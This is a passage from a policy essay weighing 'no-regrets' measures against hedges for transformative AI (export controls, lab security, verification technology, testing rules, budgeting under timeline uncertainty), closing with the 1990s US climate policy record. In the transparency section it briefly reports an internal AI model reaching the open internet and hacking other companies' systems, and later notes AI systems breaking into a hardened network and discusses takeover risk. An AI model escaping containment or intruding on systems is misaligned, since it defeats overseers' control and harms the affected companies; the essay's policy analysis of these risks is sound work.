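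Any of these measures may be worth funding, but each justifies its cost only if some assumption about AI holds. A government that trusts the "no-regrets" label may be betting on that assumption without noticing.

### Chip factories, data centres and power supply

The value of a new chip factory depends on which chips it makes and when it opens, even though chips and electricity look like the safest items on Clark's list because every modern economy needs them. Chip factories have a benefit apart from AI. A chip shortage in 2021 kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles, but most of the missing chips were cheap, older designs that a factory for advanced AI chips would not have made. Factories are also slow to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production around the end of 2024.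 At that pace, a factory approved today would open in 2031, too late to help if transformative AI arrives early.

CFG estimates that reaching the EU's target of a 20 per cent share of the chip market would cost more than €250 billion, and that Europe would still depend on other countries for packaging, designs or raw materials. It favours protecting the European companies that the rest of the industry cannot do without, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. That costs far less and is useful even if demand for AI chips collapses.

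Data centres depend more directly on demand for AI, because their chips lose value within a few years. CFG proposes "special compute zones", areas where companies can get permits quickly and use the grid connections of old coal plants. European permits can take more than 48 months. The zones are a low-regret measure, because the public loses little if nobody wants to build in them. A government that pays for a data centre is betting on demand, and CFG warns that too much investment could bring poor returns or a political backlash.

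The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, expects data centres to use 9 to 17 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. The gap between its low and high forecasts is nearly twice their 2024 share. If a utility builds for the high forecast and gets the low one, its other customers must pay for the unneeded power stations. IFP wants data-centre developers to contribute to an insurance pool that would cover this loss if they never built what they had promised. That is a sensible safeguard, but it is needed only because the spending could be regretted.

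Long-distance power lines come closer to the climate definition of no-regrets, because a line between two regions also helps after a storm. They take about ten years to plan, permit and build, according to a US Department of Energy review that IFP cites, so a line begun now would be ready around 2036. The department's $2.5 billion programme acts as a guaranteed customer for new lines and has supported 7.1 GW of capacity.

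More power may also bring transformative AI closer. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding power partly for that reason, calling energy capacity key to accelerating AI progress. IFP still counts more power as low-regret because it would lengthen the American lead over China, which generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year.

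Suppose, using invented figures, that extra power brought transformative AI forward by six months and lengthened the American lead by three. Every slow programme, from spare transformers to pathogen warning, would have six fewer months to prepare. The United States would gain three months, but only if its leading companies used them to be more careful. IFP says that companies could do this but does not show that they would, and its case for power and data centres as low-regret measures depends on their doing so.

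### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters mostly want to close the gaps in these restrictions. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China exploits.

IFP estimates that the United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 10 times as much available. It gives four reasons for the difference. The government has approved sales to China of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in other chips. Regulators do not stop foreign factories from making chips for companies that may be fronts for Chinese ones. Chinese companies can also legally rent the best American chips from cloud providers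 abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model this way, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

According to IFP, the tenfold advantage in computing power gives American AI models a lead of about eight months. IFP thinks the computing needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. If so, and if both countries know the same methods, a country with a tenth of the computing power could match the other's model within about a year. Each further tenfold gap would add the same amount of time, so a country with a hundredth of the power would need about two years.

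IFP expects tighter controls to add several months to the lead. It also wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and cites an industry estimate that this would add about seven months. IFP says the lead could exceed two years in the best case. The present lead and the gain from stopping distillation come to about 15 months, so the other measures would have to add more than nine, which is at the high end of what "several" could mean. IFP bases the tenfold figure on work it had not yet published.

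The strongest objection applies if AI arrives later. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that by 2035 the controls may have backfired, because China will have had 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. People with short timelines have doubts too. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, thinks chip controls are probably useful if AI comes early, but that they also encourage smuggling and Chinese self-sufficiency, which weakens later controls. Marsh is somewhat more hopeful about restricting chipmaking machines, because that slows China's efforts to make its own chips, but worries that it could strengthen Chinese machine makers in the long run.

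Calling export controls a no-regrets measure tacitly assumes that transformative AI will arrive before China catches up in chipmaking. If the controls have a value of 100 in that case and −50 otherwise, they are worth having only if the chance of early arrival is above one in three. Ord's estimate of that chance is well below one in three, while Kokotajlo's is above it. Export controls are therefore a hedge, and a reasonable one for somebody who shares Kokotajlo's view.

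Congress may be about to extend US chip export controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the government has not substantially updated them since December 2024. In January a House committee approved a ban of at least two years on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026). By July, lawmakers were moving to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, and China's government called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December.

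The Blackwell ban in this version would last at least 18 months, until about mid-2028. A short ban works well as a hedge because Congress can renew it if AI seems close and drop it otherwise. But it may not prevent the harm Ord describes, since Chinese companies will invest in their own chips as long as they expect the controls to return.

### Security at AI companies

An AI company's most valuable file is usually the weights of its best model, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough chips run it. IFP says that well-resourced states can steal these weights today. Export controls would achieve little if China could copy the trained models.

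Login checks, staff vetting and network monitoring also protect customers' data and ordinary trade secrets, so they easily qualify as no-regrets measures. But the companies have their own reasons to pay for them, so public money would mostly replace company spending.

Protection against the most capable states is much more expensive. RAND grades security from SL-1 to SL-5, the level meant to resist such states, and IFP says no commercial data centre is close to SL-5. IFP wants the government to build one that reaches SL-4 or SL-5. RAND estimates that a small proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale version $277 million to $345 million. It expects such a facility to keep model weights safe for five years without any research breakthrough, which puts the full-scale version at $55 million to $69 million a year over that period. The facility would run finished models,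 and a company that wanted equal protection while developing them would have to rebuild much more.

Clark worried that extreme security would make laboratories miserable and slow, and Marsh adds two other objections. The first is that weak security lets outsiders learn what a company is doing, so strong security could hide a sudden acceleration of AI research from everyone, including the government. A duty to report to the government would largely answer this objection. The second, which is speculative, is that better security could speed up the race, because a company has less reason to rush to build its next model if it expects thieves to take it.

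The value of secrecy also depends on timing. Stealing a model saves a Chinese thief roughly eight months, the length of the American lead. That could be decisive just before transformative AI but matters much less if AI improves gradually for decades. A facility that opened in 2029 would reach the end of RAND's five years in 2034, before transformative AI arrives in the middle scenario. The small pilot is therefore a low-regret measure, while SL-5 protection across the industry is a bet that transformative AI is near.

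### Technology for verifying agreements

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous AI research, each would want to know that the other was complying. IFP describes four ways to check what a data centre is doing:

- Meters record its power use. Training a model produces large coordinated peaks, while running a finished model usually draws less power and draws it more evenly.
- The chips themselves report securely what code they run.
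- Inspectors rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results, much as a tax office audits a few returns.
- An AI system that both sides trust reads the confidential records, answers only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then loses its memory.

None of these methods is mature. For example, an operator might disguise training as ordinary use or tamper with the meters. The methods also cannot reveal undeclared data centres, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for those.

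Early research is cheap by government standards. One advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Prizes could get more research for the same money. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster versions of a cryptographic method that could help with verification. Average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category.

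The supporters' best argument is option value. A $50 million programme that raised the chance of a successful agreement by one percentage point would be worth the money if the agreement was worth more than $5 billion, which is a low bar for preventing an AI catastrophe. Marsh argues that waiting makes the job harder, because the world will have many more chips to count and China will make more of its own. Marsh therefore wants the United States to start a register of AI chips now and to prepare equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Installing this equipment after a deal would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

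Verification research has almost no benefit apart from AI. Even if companies used the same tools to prove to one another that they do not train models on dangerous virology data, that would still be an AI benefit. The research is a low-regret measure while it stays small, and it is useful only if two rival governments want a deal. The tools would hardly be ready if transformative AI arrived by 2029. IFP accepts that if a deal came before they were ready, spies would have to do much of the checking.

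Verification also conflicts with other items on the same list. Verification equipment gives intruders another way in, so IFP concedes that one data centre cannot easily be both fully verifiable and as secure as SL-5 requires. Export controls encourage smuggling, which scatters chips and keeps them off any register, and they push China towards chips that other countries cannot inspect. Marsh suggests combining the two policies by letting China buy chips that carry verification hardware. A planner who scored each measure separately would miss these conflicts.

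### Transparency rules and mandatory testing

California and New York already require AI companies to publish their safety frameworks. According to IFP, neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

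Bullock (2026) argues that reporting rules and whistleblower protection improve security without significantly hindering innovation, though he does not estimate the size of that effect. He admits he cannot promise that officials will never abuse new powers, but thinks companies may welcome competent regulators if the public demands regulation. That benefit depends on the demand appearing, but reporting rules count as low-regret because a few confidential reports a year are a small burden even if it never does. IFP sensibly asks companies to share their scientific findings voluntarily and reserves legal duties for information about risk.

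People disagree much more about mandatory testing before release. Winter and Bullock include mandatory government tests in a package that they say would place only negligible burdens on companies. Clark calls mandatory testing by third parties extremely costly. They may partly mean different things, since a government can build the capacity to test models without making companies wait for the results. If companies do have to wait, the burden depends on how long the test takes. A few days would bother hardly anyone, but a few months would deprive customers of each new model for a large part of its useful life.

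A rule that applies only at release could also come too late. IFP worries most about a company using an unreleased model to automate its own research, and such a model could do harm for months before any test was required. Reports on internal use would reveal this sooner and cost less. Mandatory testing is therefore a hedge against models that become dangerous once released, and its cost recurs with every release, however long transformative AI takes to arrive.

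### Signs that a list is stretched

The most common sign that a measure depends on when AI arrives is that its proposer assumes a benefit instead of estimating it. IFP measures the benefit of export controls in months of lead but does not say what a month is worth or how much chipmakers would lose in sales. Nobody can then judge whether the controls would be worthwhile in a world without transformative AI, as a no-regrets measure should be. Some benefits are hard to price, but a proposer can at least say whether they depend on transformative AI.

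Another problem is a list that doesn't compare its items with each other or with ordinary spending. The full-scale secure data centre would cost as much as three to four years of running the larger CAISI that IFP proposes, or 1,400 to 1,700 of the hospital security upgrades in the invented example, at $200,000 each. The data centre might still be the better purchase, particularly if AI is close, but an official can't tell that from a list in which every item qualifies as no-regrets.

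Finally, the list may consist largely of what the proposer already wanted. In an earlier submission to the US government, the Institute for Progress asked for easier construction of data centres and power supply, better export controls, and a government team to evaluate models. All three reappear on its low-regret list, now as ways to manage the risks of automated AI research. Advocates of deregulation relabelled their proposals in a similar way in the climate debate. A true no-regrets measure is also one that people would have wanted anyway, so an official can check by asking for a calculation of its costs and benefits without AI. If the case for new power lines rests on supplying AI rather than preventing blackouts, for example, the proposer will need a forecast of AI first.

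## Dividing a budget between no-regrets measures and bets

A plan has to set priorities among measures that all pass the no-regrets test. Patchlight, the pathogen early-warning system and the larger CAISI would together cost about $960 million a year. The US government could afford that, but the programmes also compete for the same scarce specialists, and the test does not determine which programme should get them.

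Lead times differ too. If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029, drills and protected backups could be in place, but most new electrical transformers and most of the safer code would not. The measures that would be ready are worth their cost as protection against storms, criminals and natural epidemics, but none of them would stop a company from losing control of a model it was using to automate its own research. Measures against that danger, such as a large team that tests unreleased models, are hedges. A government that refuses every hedge is therefore betting that transformative AI will not arrive that early.

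### What a split does to regret

In the invented table of measures, a government that puts half its money into patching and half into the bet on early AI gets the average of the two measures' values. The probabilities are the same as before (0.3 late, 0.5 middle, 0.2 early).

| Choice | Late | Middle | Early | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on patching | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 52 |
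| Half on each | 10 | 30 | 85 | 35 | 35 |
| All on the bet | −20 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 18 |

The largest regret under the split is half that of patching alone. To find the best split by this rule, let x be the share of the budget that goes to the bet. The regret is 60x in the late and middle worlds and 70(1 − x) in the early world. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 7/13, or about 54 per cent, where the regret is about 32.

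This protection lowers the expected value, which is 35 for the half-and-half split and 52 for patching. A government that cared only about expected value would not need to split its budget, because the value of any mixture lies between the values of the two pure choices. It would put all the money into one or the other, depending on whether the chance of early AI is above or below 46 per cent.

That all-or-nothing answer assumes constant returns, meaning that half the money buys half the benefit. Real programmes seldom work like that. A sensible hospital programme starts with the most exposed hospitals, so its first million dollars does more good than its last. Suppose the whole budget is 100, and that spending all of it on one option yields benefits, before subtracting the cost, of 140, 160 and 150 in the three worlds for patching, and 80, 100 and 220 for the bet. Suppose also that half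 the money buys 60 per cent of each benefit. Splitting the budget equally then yields 32, 56 and 122 after costs, with an expected value of 62, which is higher than that of patching alone. If the late and middle worlds are equally likely, the split beats patching once the chance of early AI passes about 8 per cent. Ord's forecast gives the early world about 10 per cent, which would favour spending everything on patching under constant returns and dividing the money under diminishing ones.

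Some bets have a minimum size. A data centre with half the planned security may not keep out any hostile state. If the bet has no effect until it receives the full 100, splitting the money wastes half of it and leaves only half the benefit of patching, so the government loses between 20 and 30 in every world. Officials should find out what the smallest working version of each bet would cost, and fund either at least that version or nothing. For the secure data centre, this might be the small proof of concept, which RAND priced at $37 million to $50 million.

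### How much to favour the early world

The share of the budget for a world where transformative AI arrives early should depend on how likely that world is and on how much a given effort can achieve in it, which writers on the subject call leverage. The usual case for favouring the early world is that fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each contributes more. It is also easier to plan for, because it will look much like today.

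Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that it is easier to switch from preparing for early AI to preparing for late AI than the reverse, since a late arrival leaves time to change plans. He makes an exception for work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a community of experts. He tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which the technology has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. On Ord's forecast that would be around 2033, although Delaney agrees that planning for a single date is a simplification.

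An essay from the blog Multiplier tries to quantify leverage. It starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess about when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out: 15 per cent of the importance falls before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–32, 20 per cent in 2033–36 and 40 per cent later. The essay triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. After rescaling, the years before 2029 have 44 per cent of the total and the years after 2036 have 13 per cent.

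The essay applies these weights to someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective until 2036. A government faces much the same choice when it decides whether to send analysts on a long technical course or put them to work now. On Greenblatt's figures alone, the degree is worthwhile. The student loses two years that carry 15 per cent of the importance, then becomes 40 per cent more effective over years that carry 45 per cent, a gain worth 18 per cent. With the extra weights, the loss is 44 per cent and the gain about 17. The factor of three comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay concedes that it may be totally wrong. But the degree stops being worthwhile once the early years count more than 1.2 times as much as the later ones.

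Forethought's research note on leverage disputes that the early world has such a clear advantage. It argues that the value of preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, depends on how well things go afterwards. Its two authors separately guessed the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a handful of people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources. One concluded that a future in which AI research became fully automated in 2035 would be worth 29 per cent more than one in which this happened in 2027, and the other put the difference at 54 per cent. On these estimates, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

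The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition, but that funders probably do not. With only a year or two left, it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully because there is no time to recruit and train people. For work on improving the future rather than preventing a takeover, the note tentatively favours even later dates. These estimates are rough, and the note acknowledges that the 2027 case might have come out ahead if they had been made on a different day.

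Governments both fund work and do it themselves, so this advice applies to their staff and their money differently. Their existing experts should probably concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early, while large new sums will go further on preparations for the mid-2030s. The argument from neglect also applies differently to governments. A charity can expect governments to step in later if AI takes longer to arrive, but a government that expects this is relying on its own future decisions, which makes sense only for measures it can still finish in time.

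In his Forethought essay, Ord strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more against early AI, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He compares a minister who simply picks a comfortable date for AI's arrival to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it will not. But he thinks people who already specialise in making AI go well are hedging strongly, and may have gone further and bet on an early arrival. He is unsure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

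He also defends work that takes five years or more to mature, since some of it grows on its own. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago AI governance was barely a field, and governments now compete for its few hundred specialists. A training programme for government testers could grow in the same way, which is a reason to keep funding it even while most new hedging money goes to preparing for transformative AI to arrive early.

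A simple model shows how much these disputes matter to a budget. Suppose that every doubling of the money devoted to a world adds the same amount of benefit there. The best share for world i is then

share of i = pᵢwᵢ / (sum of pw over all the worlds),

where p is the probability of a world and w its leverage. The table gives the early world's share when its leverage is equal to that of the other worlds, and when it is three times as high.

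| Chance of the early world | Equal leverage | Three times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

This formula applies only to hedges, because no-regrets measures are worthwhile in every world. A government with $1 billion might spend $700 million on no-regrets measures and keep $300 million for hedges. With Ord's forecast, it would spend $30 million to $75 million of that $300 million on hedges for the early world. With a forecast like Kokotajlo's, it would spend at least $150 million to $225 million. The forecast therefore matters more than the leverage. Since $30 million would not pay for even the small version of the secure data centre, a government with Ord's forecast might do better with cheaper hedges, such as reporting rules.

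### Which mistake costs more

A government can also ask what it would lose by preparing for the wrong date. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone would see who had failed. If it arrived in 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s would have built testing laboratories and trained experts earlier than necessary.

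Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, roughly estimates how much a funder of work on AI risk gains by correcting mistaken timelines and adjusting spending to match. On his best guesses, a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines and changes to short ones improves their results by 40 per cent, while one who makes the opposite correction improves them by 20 per cent. Being wrongly confident that AI is further off therefore does about twice as much harm as being wrongly confident that it is near. The model describes a philanthropist with a fund to spend, so only the direction of the result carries over to a finance ministry.

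Sarma and colleagues do not conclude that governments should simply plan for the earliest date, because money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. They sort policies by how much they depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not. They want officials to state such assumptions openly and to tie each kind of policy to the evidence that bears on it:

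- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, skills and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting is costly.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments must build the machinery for it beforehand, because retraining schemes and changes to unemployment insurance take years.

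The infrastructure rule is the weakest of the three because it treats computing infrastructure as useful whenever transformative AI arrives, even though more computing infrastructure, like more power supply, may make it arrive sooner.

Developments since the RAND report came out in April have tested its advice on security and jobs. Its table of indicators put AI models well below expert level on FrontierMath and described their ability to carry out complex operations alone as limited. AI systems have since come close to solving FrontierMath and have broken into AISI's Zero Energy network. Economy-wide effects were not yet visible in April, and Todd still saw no large ones in October. By the report's rule, governments should already be moving money into security, while large-scale support for displaced workers can wait a little longer.

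Sarma and colleagues advise governments to start now and prioritise whatever can be done quickly, because many preparations may not be ready in time if transformative AI arrives early. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however advanced AI arrives, and to keep as many options open as possible. However, its programme includes ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, a military hedge with little other benefit.

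### What to start first

A measure's latest start date is the date when it has to be working minus its lead time. The table shows this date for five measures, using the lead times given earlier and assuming the measures have to be working by the end of 2029 in the early world and the end of 2036 in the middle one.

| Measure | Lead time | Latest start, early world | Latest start, middle world |
|---|---|---|---|
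| Restart drills and protected backups | Up to a year | End of 2028 | End of 2035 |
| New team to test AI models | About 2 years | End of 2027 | End of 2034 |
| Pathogen early-warning system | 2 to 3 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | End of 2033 to end of 2034 |
| Spare large transformers | 2.5 to 4 years | End of 2025 to mid-2027 | End of 2032 to mid-2034 |
| Long-distance power lines | About 10 years | End of 2019 | End of 2026 |

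It would be a mistake to delay drills, even though they could wait until 2028 and still be ready for a world where transformative AI arrives early. A no-regrets measure brings benefits every year, so each year of delay loses a year of benefits. A hedge brings almost nothing until transformative AI is close, so a government loses little by postponing it until its latest start date. It therefore makes sense to start the no-regrets measures now, beginning with those that return the most for each dollar and each specialist, then the hedges whose latest start dates are near, and to leave the quick hedges for later.

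A government can start a slow project early without spending much at first. A power line takes ten years, and part of that time goes to planning and permits, which cost far less than construction. A health agency can test the sewage at possible sites before it pays for a monitoring network. Each of these steps shortens the remaining lead time, and the government can still stop the project if the forecast changes.

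Slow research may also be less wasteful than it looks if transformative AI arrives early. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research on making AI safe can still give direction to the AI systems that later take over the work. That seems plausible for research, but a half-built electrical transformer can't be passed on in the same way.

### When to move the money

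The two warning signs that Sarma and colleagues suggest, multi-week software projects and mostly automated AI research, apply to plans that assume late AI. A government needs warning signs for each of its hedges, including signs that it should move money away from preparing for early AI. A possible set follows.

| Event | Position at the end of 2026 | Spending to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks alone | About one working week | Hedges that mature after 2029 |
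| Outside testers find that AI has at least doubled the pace of research at two or more companies | METR put Anthropic's total speed-up at about twofold, most of it due to AI | Testing of unreleased models, preparations for an emergency shutdown |
| An open-weight model breaks into a hardened network | Only closed models have done so | Shift from finding flaws to isolating old equipment |
| A new trial shows that AI helps novices do laboratory biology | No significant effect with mid-2025 models | Respirators and DNA screening |
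| The length of task AI can complete takes more than a year to double | 3.6 months | Hedges against early arrival |

The task-length figures come from METR, which times skilled people on tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models had reached about a working week by November. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach four weeks around the end of June 2027.

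Officials should treat that date as approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, that error equals about four months of progress either way, so AI could reach four-week tasks at any time from February to November 2027. A change in the doubling time is therefore a more reliable sign than AI reaching a particular task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the same proportional increase in task length can represent very different amounts of progress. For AI, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5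 hours. The relationship is steadier above 30 minutes, which helps when applying the trend to long tasks.

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did poorly when METR added work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system might therefore complete programming work that would take a person a month and still be unable to choose a good research project, so a government should also want evidence from inside AI companies before it concludes that transformative AI is arriving early. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities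 relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

Annual reviews would be too slow, because a task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because a new model had been measured at about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

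Moving money at every new reading would be a mistake too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their group's *AI 2027* scenario. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons measure different things, but an official who cut the hedges in February would have wanted them back by November. A reasonable compromise is to check the signs every three months, as the group now tries to do with its forecasts, and to move money only when two independent signs agree or one persists for two reviews. The reviews should cover only the hedges, so that changing forecasts do not disrupt hospital upkeep or drills for grid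 operators.

A government can also hold some money back until the evidence is clearer. Suppose that, in the invented example, it spends half the budget on patching and keeps the rest in reserve. It spends the reserve on the bet if a warning comes, and on patching if none has come by a set date. Assuming constant returns, no loss from the delay and a usable warning whenever AI comes early, the plan yields 40 in the late world, 60 in the middle and 85 in the early. Its expected value is 59, against 52 for spending everything on patching now. But if early AI comes without a usable warning, the reserve is still unspent and the government gets only 25. The reserve is therefore worth holding only if the chance that early AI would come with a usable warning is above 42 per cent.

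The chance of using a reserve in time depends on how quickly the government can spend it. Six months' warning is enough to buy respirators or pay a secure site to expand if the legislature has already authorised the money and officials have drafted the contracts, but it is not enough to set up a testing team. The reserve should therefore be small and pay only for hedges with short lead times. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) modelled the same problem for philanthropists and found that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They were spending at most 3 per cent at the time.

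## What no-regrets policy achieved in the climate debate

For most of the 1990s the United States relied on no-regrets measures for its climate policy, under presidents of both parties. Officials expected these measures to hold greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 close to their 1990 level, but emissions rose by about 14 per cent. The approach made it easier for the Senate to accept a voluntary climate treaty, but did not persuade senators to accept binding limits five years later.

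### What officials took from the IPCC

People who wanted very different policies made the no-regrets argument before the IPCC took it up in June 1990. In January 1989 Secretary of State James Baker said that the first steps against global warming should make sense on their own merits while scientists learned more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel : Act Quickly on Global Warming, Baker Asks*. A year later the environmental scientist Donella Meadows used the same argument to attack President George H. W. Bush for doing nothing, writing that every policy that cuts greenhouse pollution "is worth doing even if there is no greenhouse effect" (Meadows, 1990). Her list included stopping deforestation, controlling population growth and rethinking the purposes of economic growth, and she expected that owners of coal and oil might have to leave it in the ground forever.

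The IPCC turned the idea into official advice. Its *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III (Formulation of Response Strategies)* (1990) concluded that the most effective strategies, especially in the short term, were "beneficial for reasons other than climate change and justifiable in their own right". They should also be cost-effective, compatible with economic growth and easy to change as knowledge improved. But the working group presented these measures as a beginning and told governments to prepare at once for more intensive action, which could include emissions targets.

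The Bush administration adopted the criteria and paid for research, but went no further. *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett 2008), a history written for Congress, describes the administration's plan of December 1992 as mostly a collection of what the government was already doing. The plan included a new energy law, which Congress had passed largely in response to Iraq's takeover of Kuwait, and voluntary programmes such as Green Lights, which encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. A regulatory standard for landfills, which give off methane, accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the expected emissions savings.

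Officials had some reason to expect that cutting emissions would be cheap. In 1991 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that, with the right policies, the United States could cut or offset 10 to 40 per cent of its 1990 emissions at low cost, or even at a saving.

### Two plans that missed

President Clinton's plan of October 1993 set an explicit goal of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. It listed nearly 50 programmes, some new and some expanded from the Bush plan. Most were voluntary. One paid manufacturers to make more efficient equipment, and another encouraged employers to offer staff cash instead of a parking space. Parker and Blodgett report the plan's forecasts and its result.

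| Forecast or result | US emissions in 2000 compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| 1992 forecast with no new measures | 13% higher |
| Bush plan, 1992 | 1.4% to 6% higher |
| Clinton plan, 1993 | About the same |
| Clinton administration's revised forecast, 1997 | 13% higher |
| Actual | 14.3% higher |

Emissions in 2000 were higher than officials had forecast in 1992 on the assumption of no new measures. The programmes may still have reduced emissions, because that forecast may have been too low. In 1993 officials expected the programmes to save the equivalent of 109 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2000. By 1997 they had cut that estimate to 76 million and raised their estimate of emissions without the programmes by 157 million tonnes. The programmes' smaller savings therefore explain about a sixth of the miss, and the low forecast explains the rest. Even if every programme had worked as planned,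 emissions would have ended up roughly 11 per cent above their 1990 level.

The Clinton administration blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fully fund the programmes. Growth fits the figures much better, since underfunding could account for at most the 33 million tonnes that the programmes failed to deliver.

A no-regrets plan does not adjust automatically when a forecast is wrong. Officials choose each measure because it pays for itself, so the total emissions cut is whatever those measures add up to. When the economy grew faster than expected, the country needed larger cuts to reach its goal, but that did not make more measures pass the no-regrets test. Officials also had few ways to force larger cuts. Parker and Blodgett point out that both administrations chose this approach partly to avoid asking Congress for new regulatory powers.

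### A treaty without limits

In the negotiations for the UN climate convention, which began in 1991, European governments wanted specific targets and dates, but the United States refused. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history of the treaty, attributes the refusal largely to the projected economic cost, while Parker and Blodgett emphasise doubts about the science. American negotiators made "no regrets" one of their three principles, and the Europeans reluctantly gave way. Under the final text, developed countries would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for failing.

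Some senators worried about the cost, foreign competitors and how little the treaty required of developing countries. They accepted it because it was not binding, and the United States ratified it in October 1992.

By 1996 it was clear that many countries would miss the goal, and ministers called for legally binding targets. On 25 July 1997, before the negotiations in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries over the same period. Business and labour had both lobbied for this position, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Lessons of Kyoto*. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

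Parker and Blodgett attribute the change to what each agreement would have cost if the optimists were wrong. Sceptics could tolerate the claim that cuts were nearly free as long as the country could miss its goal. Under binding limits, they would have had to rely on that claim, and estimates of Kyoto's annual cost ranged from $5.5 billion to $200 billion. The voluntary treaty therefore won their votes without changing their minds about the cost of cutting emissions.

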